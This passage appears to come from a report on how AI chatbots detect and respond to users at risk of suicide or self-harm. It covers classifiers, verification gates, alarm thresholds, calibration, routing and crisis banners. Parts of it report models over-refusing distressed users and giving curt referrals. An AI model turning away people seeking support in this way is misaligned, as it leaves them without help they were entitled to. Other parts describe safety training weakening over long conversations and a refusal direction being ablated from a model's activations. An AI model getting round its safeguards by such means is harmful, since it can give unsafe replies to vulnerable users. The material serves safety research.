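4. Ash also enters a monitored mode, with closer safety checks on the chat model's replies. This lasts for up to five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first.

The banner appears independently of the chat model's reply. If a user talks calmly about a suicide attempt from years ago, the conversation can continue normally below the banner, without forcing the chatbot into a crisis script.

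The monitored mode addresses a weakness of filters that act on one message and then reset. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used a language model to play users in crisis on real companion apps. In one conversation, a content filter stepped in only at turn 18, long after the simulated user had begun to describe a plan, and discussion of the plan resumed at turn 19. Five turns of closer monitoring would help when a user returns to the subject immediately, but a user who returned ten turns later would presumably need to trigger the classifier again.

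One user of Ash had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of suicidal risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag these messages. The chat model recognised the code and gave crisis resources, probably because it had the earlier explanation. This is a single case that the company chose to report, but it shows why a detector needs the earlier turns and why a second, independent system is useful. In the company's audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80, though the chat model gave crisis resources in all but three of those.

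### A multi-turn safety architecture

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, July 2026) describes a design that connects detection more closely to the chatbot's reply. Most of the team work at Sword Health, a digital health company. Their system adds three components to an existing chatbot.

The first is a small classifier with 4 billion parameters. After every user message, it reads the whole conversation so far and outputs "safe", "self-harm" or "harm to others". The team set it to favour sensitivity, and it cannot trigger an escalation by itself.

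The team used GPT-5-chat with a written escalation policy as a verification gate, which checks flagged messages for current or future risk. The gate typically dismisses metaphors, academic discussion and accounts of past events with no sign of present danger, but a past attempt can still count if the rest of the conversation suggests current risk.

If the gate confirms the risk, an escalation protocol adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt before it replies. The instructions depend on the type of risk, and when the signs are ambiguous, they include asking a clarifying question first. The system also tracks the conversation's state, so the instructions stay in force over later turns without the chatbot restarting the same crisis script each time.

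Areias and colleagues turned mental health narratives from the public dataset CRADLE Bench into 200 invented patient profiles. A language model played the patients in conversations with GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the safety system. To make the comparison fair, each pair of conversations had the same history up to the first confirmed escalation. This produced 662 conversations with 9,348 turns.

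Five licensed psychologists, who did not know which version they were reading, labelled the conversations turn by turn. All five read the conversations from 60 of the profiles, and three read those from each of the others. A conversation counted as risky if any reader saw risk, which made 499 of the 662 risky, 286 of them for self-harm.

| Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
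| Simulated conversations, either type of risk | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Simulated conversations, self-harm only | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| CRADLE Bench, single Reddit posts | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Aegis 2.0, single prompts written by people | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Specificity for self-harm was 1.00, so nearly all the false alarms in the simulated conversations were about harm to others. Accuracy did not fall significantly in longer conversations, though every conversation had fewer than 50 turns. This is encouraging for a separate detector, because chatbots' own safeguards can weaken over long chats.

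On average, the system first flagged risk 1.9 turns later than the psychologists did. The median delay was zero, so it was on time in at least half of the conversations but several turns late in some of the others. When the psychologists disagreed with each other about when risk began, they differed by about two turns on average.

The psychologists rated each conversation's escalation as proper, too weak, too strong or absent. With the safety system, the estimated probability of a proper escalation rose from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, with wide margins of uncertainty. GPT-5-chat, the more capable model, had less room to improve, so a company with a strong chatbot would probably see a gain closer to GPT-5-chat's.

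The test's main weakness is that it used simulated patients. GPT-5-chat turned the narratives into the patients' backstories and also served as the verification gate, which may have made the patients easier for the gate to interpret than real people would be. Three quarters of the conversations contained risk, a far higher share than in ordinary chat traffic. The test also did not measure severity or distinguish non-suicidal self-injury from suicidal intent, so it cannot show whether the system would recognise the cases that need urgent action.

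### What the large companies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic say much less about their detectors. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds, but did not say how often these failures happened. A lower threshold would help if the classifier ranks dangerous content above harmless content but scores it too low. It would help much less with a message that looks harmless without its context.

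OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes how the company updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would use earlier signs of distress when interpreting a later request. In internal tests on long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%.

OpenAI does not give the rates of safe responses before and after the update. If the rate rose by half, it was at most 67% before the update, and if it rose by 50 percentage points, it was at most 50%. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. It also reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the added safety context. This is some evidence against overreaction, but it does not measure how often false alarms occur.

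Anthropic uses a small model to scan active conversations on Claude.ai. This classifier flags possible suicidal ideation and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's published suicide-risk protocol, it also flags users who want advice on helping someone else. A flag brings up a banner with crisis resources. According to Anthropic's help pages, these can include helplines and a digital safety plan, which is a short personal plan for getting through suicidal moments.

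Anthropic's classifier flags more than personal risk. A novelist writing about self-harm and a person in crisis may see the same banner, which is reasonable if the banner is the only consequence. The flag would be a bad basis for alerting a relative, because it does not identify who is at risk. Anthropic has published test results for Claude's replies but no sensitivity or specificity figures for the classifier.

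Without such figures, outsiders can only test the finished product. The L.A. Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in which long conversations about suicide rarely led to parental alerts. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. A missing alert could mean that the classifier missed the risk, that a reviewer dismissed it, or that the account link was not working.

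### Other languages and voice

A detector that works in English may fail in other languages, even if its language model is fluent in them. In Chinese, the two characters for "want to die" (*xiǎng sǐ*) also begin an everyday phrase for missing someone badly (*xiǎng sǐ nǐ le*). A keyword rule would flag both, which is why *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* describes handling such idioms as important in Chinese.

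Data preparation can also cause a detector to miss risk. Wang and colleagues removed messages shorter than three characters, which would delete "want to die" in Chinese if someone sent it alone. They also removed emojis, which some users use as code. The best model in their main results reached a macro F1 of about 77 out of 100 across six risk categories, with three worked examples per category in the prompt.

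Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its detector's accuracy by language. A company that operates in 50 countries therefore needs labelled conversations from native speakers, and perhaps a different threshold for each language. Translating everything into English first is cheaper, but the translation may lose the slang or pun that showed the person was at risk.

Voice adds another source of error if the detector works from a transcript. Speech recognition can reverse a speaker's meaning by transcribing "I can't go on" as "I can go on", and mistakes are more likely when someone is crying, whispering or slurring their words. The transcript also leaves out those sounds, which may themselves be signs of danger. A classifier could analyse the audio directly, but it would need its own tests across accents, ages and speech disabilities. The tests by Krishnan and colleagues and by Areias and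 colleagues used only written text, so they provide no evidence about speech.

### Memory across sessions

A detector that reads only the current conversation, even all of it, can miss warning signs from earlier ones. For example, a user may explain in one chat that "going home" means dying, then use the phrase in the next, where it looks harmless. Areias and colleagues did not track risk across sessions but recommend that future systems do so.

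OpenAI has begun to do this with "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI again did not give the starting rate.

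The notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The averages don't show whether most notes had small errors or a few had serious ones. A serious error in a note would do more damage than one confined to a single conversation, because it would affect how ChatGPT interprets later chats. For example, if a note attributed a brother's suicidal thoughts to the user, the user might get crisis messages for weeks without knowing why.

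Notes also go out of date. Someone who was suicidal in March may be well in May and ask an ordinary question about medication for a parent. A system that still relies on the March note may refuse to answer, but deleting the note may cause it to miss a relapse. OpenAI consulted mental health experts on how long earlier context should count, but it has not published the period. Users also lose some privacy when a system keeps such notes.

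## Setting the alarm threshold when emergencies are rare

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be before the system acts. That choice is hard because few users are in danger at any one time, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

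### How many flags are correct

PPV, the share of flags that are true cases, depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. The fraction of all users who are at risk and get a flag is sensitivity × base rate. The fraction who are not at risk but get a flag anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). PPV is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

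A hypothetical service has one million weekly users, 0.15% of whom are at risk, and its detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

- Of the 1,500 users at risk, it flags 1,425 and misses 75.
- Of the 998,500 others, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985.
- It raises 11,410 flags in all, and 1,425 of them are correct, a PPV of about 12.5%.

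Seven of every eight flags are therefore false. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a detector that found all 1,500 people would still have a PPV of 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would lift PPV to 59%, since nearly all the errors come from the large group of users who are not at risk.

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested this on patient records. Flagging the 5% of patients with the highest scores identified 41% of those who died by suicide within seven days of leaving hospital, and 0.19% of the flags were correct. Flagging the top 20% identified 79% of them, but only 0.09% of the flags were correct. Many developers choose a high threshold. In the meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy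 for suicide and self-harm*, pooled sensitivity was generally below 50% and specificity above 90%, so the models typically missed more cases than they found.

### Adding a second stage

Suppose the service passes every flag to a verifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, whose errors are independent of the first detector's.

| | At risk | Not at risk | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
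| Flagged by the detector | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| Confirmed by the verifier | 1,354 | 499 | 73% |

The verifier removes 95% of the false flags, and most of the remaining flags are correct. But it also removes the flags on 71 people at risk, which brings the total missed to 146. At the same rates, a service with a billion weekly users, like ChatGPT, would produce about 499,000 false flags and miss about 146,000 people at risk every week.

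Real verifiers probably do worse, because their errors are not independent of the detector's. Both stages process the same text, and both may misclassify a convincing farewell letter in a novel for the same reason. Suppose a fifth of the detector's false flags are of this kind, and the verifier confirms half of those and 5% of the rest. About 1,400 false flags would remain, and PPV would be 49% instead of 73%.

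In the worst case, the verifier would not raise PPV at all. A verifier with 95% specificity on ordinary users would wrongly confirm about 50,000 of the 998,500 who are not at risk, and all 9,985 users the detector falsely flagged could be among them. Developers therefore need to measure a verifier's specificity on conversations that the first stage has already flagged.

Shared errors are less harmful among the true cases. If both models tend to miss the same hidden or indirect statements, the people the detector found were the easier cases, so the verifier will dismiss fewer than 71 of them.

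There is little direct evidence on how far such errors overlap. The closest comes from Krishnan and colleagues, who combined several language models by majority vote. The vote scored a macro F1 of 0.542, below the 0.562 of the best single model. If the models had been equally good and made independent errors, the vote would have beaten each of them. They differed in quality, so the result does not prove that they shared errors, but it is a reason not to assume that another model adds much new information.

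### The same detector in different populations

The PPV measured in one service is a poor guide to the PPV in another, because the base rate may be very different. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), 18 of the 60 test calls were high-risk, a far larger share than in ordinary chats. The table applies the illustrative detector, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, to four base rates.

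| Base rate | Where it might apply | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | A rarer emergency, such as an attempt in progress (assumed rate) | 0.9% |
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users with explicit signs of planning or intent in a given week | 12.5% |
| 1% | Conversations on Ash that mention suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 49% |
| 30% | High-risk calls in the helpline test | 98% |

Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. A language model used to label the conversations flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others, so 54.5% of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV). If only 0.15% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 15%.

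Even that 15% is very uncertain. The judge's sensitivity of 100% is based on six cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.1% to 100%. The interval for specificity is much narrower, at 98.1% to 99.7%, but it affects PPV more. At a base rate of 0.15%, PPV would be about 7% at the low end of that interval and 33% at the high end.

The calculation also mixes units, because the Ash figures are per conversation and OpenAI's 0.15% is per user. The judge wrongly flagged about 0.8% of harmless conversations. If a user had ten such conversations in a week and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 8%, and PPV per user would fall below 2%. The real fall would probably be smaller, since some users would get several false flags each. The labels also differ, since Ash's six cases include any suicidal thoughts or self-injury, while OpenAI's figure covers only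 explicit planning or intent.

### When a flag justifies acting

Critics of suicide prediction often point to its low positive predictive value (PPV). In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue that risk assessment cannot be a practical basis for preventing suicide. They cite a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They want mental health services to offer every patient an adequate standard of care instead.

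Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that nobody can judge a positive predictive value without knowing what a flag leads to. They cite an economic analysis of US primary care in which safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7%.

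Those figures do not apply to actions that reveal a secret or send strangers to someone's home. A general rule has to account for the harm of acting on a false alarm as well as the benefit of responding to a real emergency.

Let *p* be the probability that the person is in a true emergency. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if they are, compared with not acting, and *H* the harm of acting if they are not. Acting has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

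*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues apply this rule to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019). They estimate that severe illness or death follows 5% of unnecessary operations, 95% of missed cancers and 15% of treated ones. *H* is therefore 5 and *B* is 95 − 15 = 80, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. A surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer found.

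*B* depends on how well the action works and how bad the emergency is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as serious as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth giving to people whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. Likewise, an alert to a relative who never reads messages has almost no benefit, however great the danger. If an action tends to make true emergencies worse, *B* is negative and no level of certainty justifies the action.

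### A banner, an alert and a police visit

The table applies the rule to three responses to a flag. The values are invented and scaled so that the harm of one unneeded banner is 1.

| Action | *H* | *B* | Act when *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banner with crisis resources | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Alert to a contact the user has chosen | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Police visit | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |

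*H* rises down the table because a mistake does more harm as the response escalates. *B* is modest for a police visit because even a justified visit can harm a person who is suicidal. Someone who believes a justified visit usually saves a life might set *B* at 8,000, which would lower the threshold to 20%. The threshold for police visits therefore depends heavily on evidence about their effects.

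With these values, a flag from the detector, which has a 12.5% chance of being correct, would justify a banner but not an alert. A flag that the verifier has confirmed, which has a 73% chance of being correct, would justify an alert but not a police visit. The three actions need different thresholds. A single threshold of 0.5% would send police to many people who were almost certainly safe, while one of 80% would withhold even a helpline number from a user with a 70% chance of being in an emergency.

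The verifier removes 9,486 false flags but misses 71 people at risk whom the detector had flagged, or about 133 false flags removed for each person missed. That is too few to use it for the banner, because by the same values one justified banner is worth 200 unneeded ones. The service should show the banner as soon as the detector flags someone and use the verifier only before an alert. Slingshot AI shows Ash's banner only after a verifier confirms the risk, which would make sense if its first filter flags far more harmless messages than the detector in this example.

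A further problem with police visits is that the emergencies that might justify them are the rarest. If 0.01% of users had an attempt in progress, only about 15% of the flags would be correct even after both stages. Some cases could still pass 80%, because an explicit statement that an attempt is under way is much stronger evidence than an average flag. But a company could not send police just because the two models agreed.

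When a score is uncertain, the best response is often to find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two thresholds for doctors, who withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. A chatbot can often test by asking the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide. This takes little effort, although some people will deny having such thoughts. If a user describes an attempt in progress, further testing would only lose time.

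### Who should choose the values

Test data alone cannot supply *H* and *B*. Choosing the threshold that produces the fewest errors treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, as Wynants and colleagues point out. In the illustration, the first detector makes 10,060 errors, while a detector that never flagged anyone would make only 1,500, so a service that only minimized errors would do better to switch its detector off.

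It is easier to ask people how many false alarms they would accept to reach one person in danger. Someone who would accept four false alarms is choosing a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and someone who would accept 19 is choosing 5%. Wynants and colleagues recommend collecting a range of these answers and checking how a model performs across that range. They also note that doctors and patients tend to weigh these outcomes differently, and that the patients' views matter more in the end.

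The people who run the service usually choose the threshold. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes how leaders of US health systems choose thresholds for suicide prediction models. These leaders consider the models' accuracy, how well the intervention works and how many patients their staff can see.

Staff capacity can end up determining the threshold. When Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash's conversations, the LLM judge read each one four times. At first, a single flag in those four runs sent a conversation for clinical review, unless Ash's own classifier had already caught it. The team later required three flags because clinicians could not keep up with the false positives. Of the 576 conversations the judge flagged in the first batch, 318 had only one or two flags, so the stricter rule would have removed more than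 half. Reassuringly, the team found no case among those 318 in which a person at risk had gone without crisis resources. But a service that raises its threshold to reduce workload may miss more emergencies than anyone would have chosen to accept.

OpenAI says mental health experts helped it decide when ChatGPT should create safety summaries, which are notes about earlier signs of risk. It does not appear to have published its alert thresholds or the values behind them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI gives medicine an opportunity to state such values openly, instead of leaving them unstated or letting professionals alone decide them.

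One reason not to leave these decisions to a chatbot company is that a missed emergency may lead to a lawsuit against it, while the user bears most of the harm of a false alarm. Clinicians can estimate what an action achieves, but users, including people who have been through a crisis, know more about the harm a mistaken one does. For an opt-in alert, the company could also let each user choose how certain it must be before sending one. Seyedsalehi and Fazel likewise allow for thresholds that vary between patients, for example a higher one for hospital admission if the person has good support at home.

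### Scores that stop meaning what they did

The decision rule requires a probability, but many classifiers produce scores that only look like probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the users who score 20% are true cases. Krishnan and colleagues divided OpenAI's moderation scores into four risk levels, choosing the cut points 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 based on how the scores were distributed. A score of 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance of an emergency.

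Developers often train classifiers on data with a much higher share of true cases than real traffic, which can make the scores far higher than the actual probabilities. If half of the training examples were true cases, a score of 90% would correspond to a probability of only about 1.3% where the base rate is 0.15%. Under the values above, that is high enough to show a banner but far too low to send an alert.

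Common accuracy measures do not reveal this problem. AUC, for example, depends only on whether true cases score higher than other cases. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave AUC unchanged, yet a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that suicide prediction researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration.

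A score can also stop meaning the same thing when the company updates its models. A new classifier may score the same conversation differently. Even if the classifier stays the same, a chatbot that starts asking more direct questions will get different answers from users. If the detector is a language model, editing its prompt can have the same effect as moving the threshold. After Krishnan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level when in doubt, its F1 for separating severe posts from milder ones rose from 0.776 to 0.818.

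Small changes in specificity matter because so many users are not at risk. If the illustrative detector's specificity fell from 99% to 98%, its false flags would double to 19,970 and its PPV would fall below 7%. A test on 200 harmless conversations would probably not reveal the change, since it would produce about four false flags instead of two. After each update, a team therefore needs to rescore thousands of harmless conversations as well as known emergencies, and reset the threshold if necessary.

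Changing the threshold will not help if the system ranks people's risk in the wrong order. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, a Becker's Behavioral Health article, reports on a study of OpenAI's health service in which crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones. If those alerts depend on a single score, any threshold low enough to trigger alerts in the missed scenarios would also keep the unneeded alerts. The researchers tested the system at one point in time and called for continued independent evaluation as models change.

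### Calibration across groups

A score may be calibrated across all users and still be wrong for some of them. Suppose a classifier was trained on little text in a certain dialect and gives speakers of that dialect half the score they should have. A speaker with a 30% chance of being in an emergency would score 15% and fall below the 20% threshold for an alert. If the classifier instead flagged the dialect's ordinary expressions as threats of self-harm, its speakers would get more false alarms than other users. There seems to be no published test of self-harm detectors across dialects.

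The closest evidence comes from *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, which tested one group of models on Arabic calls and another on machine translations of the same calls into English. The English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and raised six false alarms among the other 42. The Arabic model found 12 and raised three false alarms. With so few calls, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the Arabic model is not necessarily worse. It may have a stricter threshold, which would make it find fewer high-risk calls and raise fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold for Arabic might then remove much of the difference.

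Groups can also differ in their base rates, in which case a detector cannot treat them equally on every measure. Suppose 0.3% of one group and 0.1% of another are at risk, and the detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity for both. About 22% of flags would be correct in the first group and 9% in the second. Equalising these percentages (the PPV) would require the detector to miss more people, or raise more false alarms, in one group than in the other. If *H* and *B* are the same for both groups, the decision rule favours acting at the same calibrated probability in both.

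A police visit is likely to do more harm in a community that faces a higher risk of police violence, which is an argument for setting a higher threshold for police visits there. But a company would then have to infer users' race or background from their chats, which is itself an intrusion. It could avoid this by setting a higher threshold for police visits to all users.

Checking calibration for each group takes a lot of data. At a base rate of 0.15%, a team would have to review about 67,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 true cases, and repeat this for every language or dialect. Reviewing only users with high scores would take far less work, but it would miss at-risk people whom the model scored too low.

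## Changing the chatbot's reply after a flag

Once a score passes the threshold, companies can change what the user sees next in five main ways, and many products combine several.

| Option | How it works | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | A different model writes the next reply | The tone may change just after the user has confided something |
| Added instructions | The service inserts guidance for this kind of risk into the model's prompt | The model may not follow it |
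| Crisis banner | The app shows helplines next to the conversation, whatever the model writes | The user can ignore it |
| Ending the exchange | The service shows a helpline number and stops replying | The user may have nobody else to talk to |
| Connection to a counsellor | The app opens a call or chat with a trained person, if the user agrees | Someone has to be available at all hours |

### OpenAI's router

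OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* noted that this was a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models for these conversations because they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

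By late September, users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, were complaining about the replies they got. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog. Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing the router and that it could temporarily switch models for individual messages within a chat. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

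That last safeguard helps only people who already suspect that the model has changed. A user who has just described wanting to die may notice that the chatbot suddenly sounds different and conclude that they said something wrong. The router works message by message, so the old tone may return a minute later. OpenAI could show a notice whenever another model takes over. That would be more honest, but users would also learn that the system had flagged them.

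Reasoning models are also slow, which is a drawback when someone is in crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) switched to sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, so that help came sooner. This applied when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. The company evidently decided that a fast model with better training was good enough for these conversations.

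It is unclear how much OpenAI still routes conversations to a different model. Its May 2026 post on sensitive conversations describes better training and the use of notes about earlier signs of risk, but does not mention switching models. By then the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. According to another OpenAI post from that month, ChatGPT may still refer the user to human help.

### OpenAI's compliance figures

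OpenAI published results for its updated GPT-5 model on 27 October 2025. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the model complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Failures fell by about 61%, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in a sample of 630.

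None of these figures isolates the effect of routing. The 91% is for a retrained model, and the 65% covers a period when OpenAI introduced the model and other safeguards together. The automated scores also measure how closely replies follow OpenAI's own rules, and experts do not fully agree on what those rules should be. Clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

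### Banners and cut-offs

Anthropic's banner leaves the conversation running. Saltz and Leibowicz also list a partnership between Anthropic and the International Association for Suicide Prevention.

Unlike a referral that the model writes itself, a banner appears even if the model's reply is poor, and the company can check its phone numbers in advance. A language model may give an outdated number or make one up. But the company needs a correct list of numbers for every country where it has users. THE Journal (2025) reported in September that OpenAI was still adapting its mental health resources for users outside the United States and Europe.

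Google's published policy for Gemini was stricter when Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies in February 2026. If a prompt was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini would redirect the user to crisis results without continuing the conversation. In tests seven months later, Gemini models continued the conversation. However, the researchers used a developer interface, which may lack the filters in Google's own app, so the tests do not show that Google has changed its policy.

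Other companies had fewer safeguards. Saltz and Leibowicz describe reports that xAI's Grok gave crisis resources inconsistently. Meta offered a safety classifier to developers who build on its Llama models, but let them decide whether to block replies or show banners. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on self-harm from DeepSeek. As far as they knew, no company connected users at risk directly to a human helper.

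### Telling the model about the risk

A service can give the existing model more information instead of switching models or showing a banner. It can pass on only the classifier's label, or also explain how to respond. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested the two approaches separately.

They gave eight language models 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 other social media posts from a self-harm dataset, and 243 posts from X about self-harm. Each model answered every post under four conditions: the post alone, the post with labels, the post with a written protocol, and the post with both.

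The labels did not state a clinical risk level. For the r/SuicideWatch posts, they named themes that a classifier had found, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other posts, they only marked the content as self-harm. The protocol, which the team wrote with clinicians, did distinguish three levels of concern:

- **Crisis:** put immediate safety first, give crisis resources and connect the person to someone they trust.
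- **Elevated:** acknowledge the person's feelings, ask directly about safety and encourage them to seek support.
- **Standard:** respond with empathy and avoid unnecessary crisis measures.

When a model received both the labels and the protocol, the labels determined the level. Every r/SuicideWatch post counted as a crisis, and every post in the other two sets as elevated.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, graded the replies without knowing which condition each came from. It checked for refusals and for 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief. A reply counted as risky if it had at least one of these faults.

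| What the model received | Risky replies |
| --- | --- |
| The post alone | 17.8% to 63.9% on r/SuicideWatch, depending on the model |
| Post and labels | On r/SuicideWatch, significantly more in four of the eight models and significantly fewer in none |
| Post and protocol | Significantly fewer in 22 of 24 comparisons across the three sets |
| Post, labels and protocol | 1.9% to 3.3% on r/SuicideWatch, and significantly fewer in all 24 comparisons |

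Labels alone made the models more willing to answer, but their answers were often worse. On r/SuicideWatch, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On the posts from X, Gemma 3 27B overlooked distress less often, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. These inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable support services and unwarranted advice to escalate. A developer who passes a flag to the chatbot without instructions may therefore get a more alarmed reply that is no more helpful.

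The experiment also offers a partial explanation for the refusals. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Goel and colleagues subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for ordinary harmful ones, which gave them a direction in the model's internal space. None of the requests concerned suicide or self-harm, yet in the two models that refused most often, this direction predicted which disclosures they would refuse, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.93. It seems that training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it turn away people who are only describing their distress.

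Removing this direction from the activations cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 34.0% to 0.3% but raised its risky replies from 48.2% to 71.9%, in a sample that included every r/SuicideWatch post the model had originally refused. The protocol must therefore do more than stop the model from refusing.

The protocol's real benefit is probably smaller than the measured gain. The same team helped write the protocol and adapted the grading rubric, so the protocol may have included instructions to do much of what the grader rewarded. Each test used a single post, and most of the models were small. Even so, the gain is large, and a developer only has to add text to a prompt to use the protocol.

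### Long conversations

Instructions and training can both become less effective as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" after many exchanges, according to the news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. In the company's example, the chatbot correctly gives a helpline number when a user first mentions intent, but much later gives an answer that breaks its rules. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Anthropic has described similar difficulties.

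This weakness is particularly serious for people who are suicidal, because some of them talk to a chatbot for hours or return to the same chat for weeks. A safeguard that works in the first ten messages may have failed by the time they are in most danger.

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI said that its latest models maintained "over 95% reliability" in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI did not define reliability there. If the figure means that 95% of conversations had no failure, one in 20 of these difficult conversations still went wrong. If it means that 95% of replies were safe, and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have only about an 8% chance of containing no unsafe reply. OpenAI's May 2026 update still produced a large improvement in long conversations about self-harm, which suggests that the earlier models had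 not solved the problem.

Developers can rely less on the model's original training. The system that Areias and colleagues built keeps its added instructions active in later turns, and a banner appears no matter how long the chat has lasted. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which may end some conversations before the safeguards weaken.

### A short referral or a longer conversation

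If replies become less reliable over time, a company might have the chatbot give a helpline number and then stop replying, since it could agree with a hopeless belief or give bad advice in any further reply. A chatbot that keeps talking may also become a substitute for people who could help. Axios mentioned the broader idea of no longer letting chatbots act as therapists, or no longer designing them to seem like people at all.

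Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that companies use short referrals mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. They point out that some chatbots readily discuss ordinary sadness but respond to more serious questions with a refusal or a standard helpline message. A teenager talking about their distress for the first time may take that message as a rejection and not try again. An adult who has had a bad experience with a helpline gains little from seeing its number.

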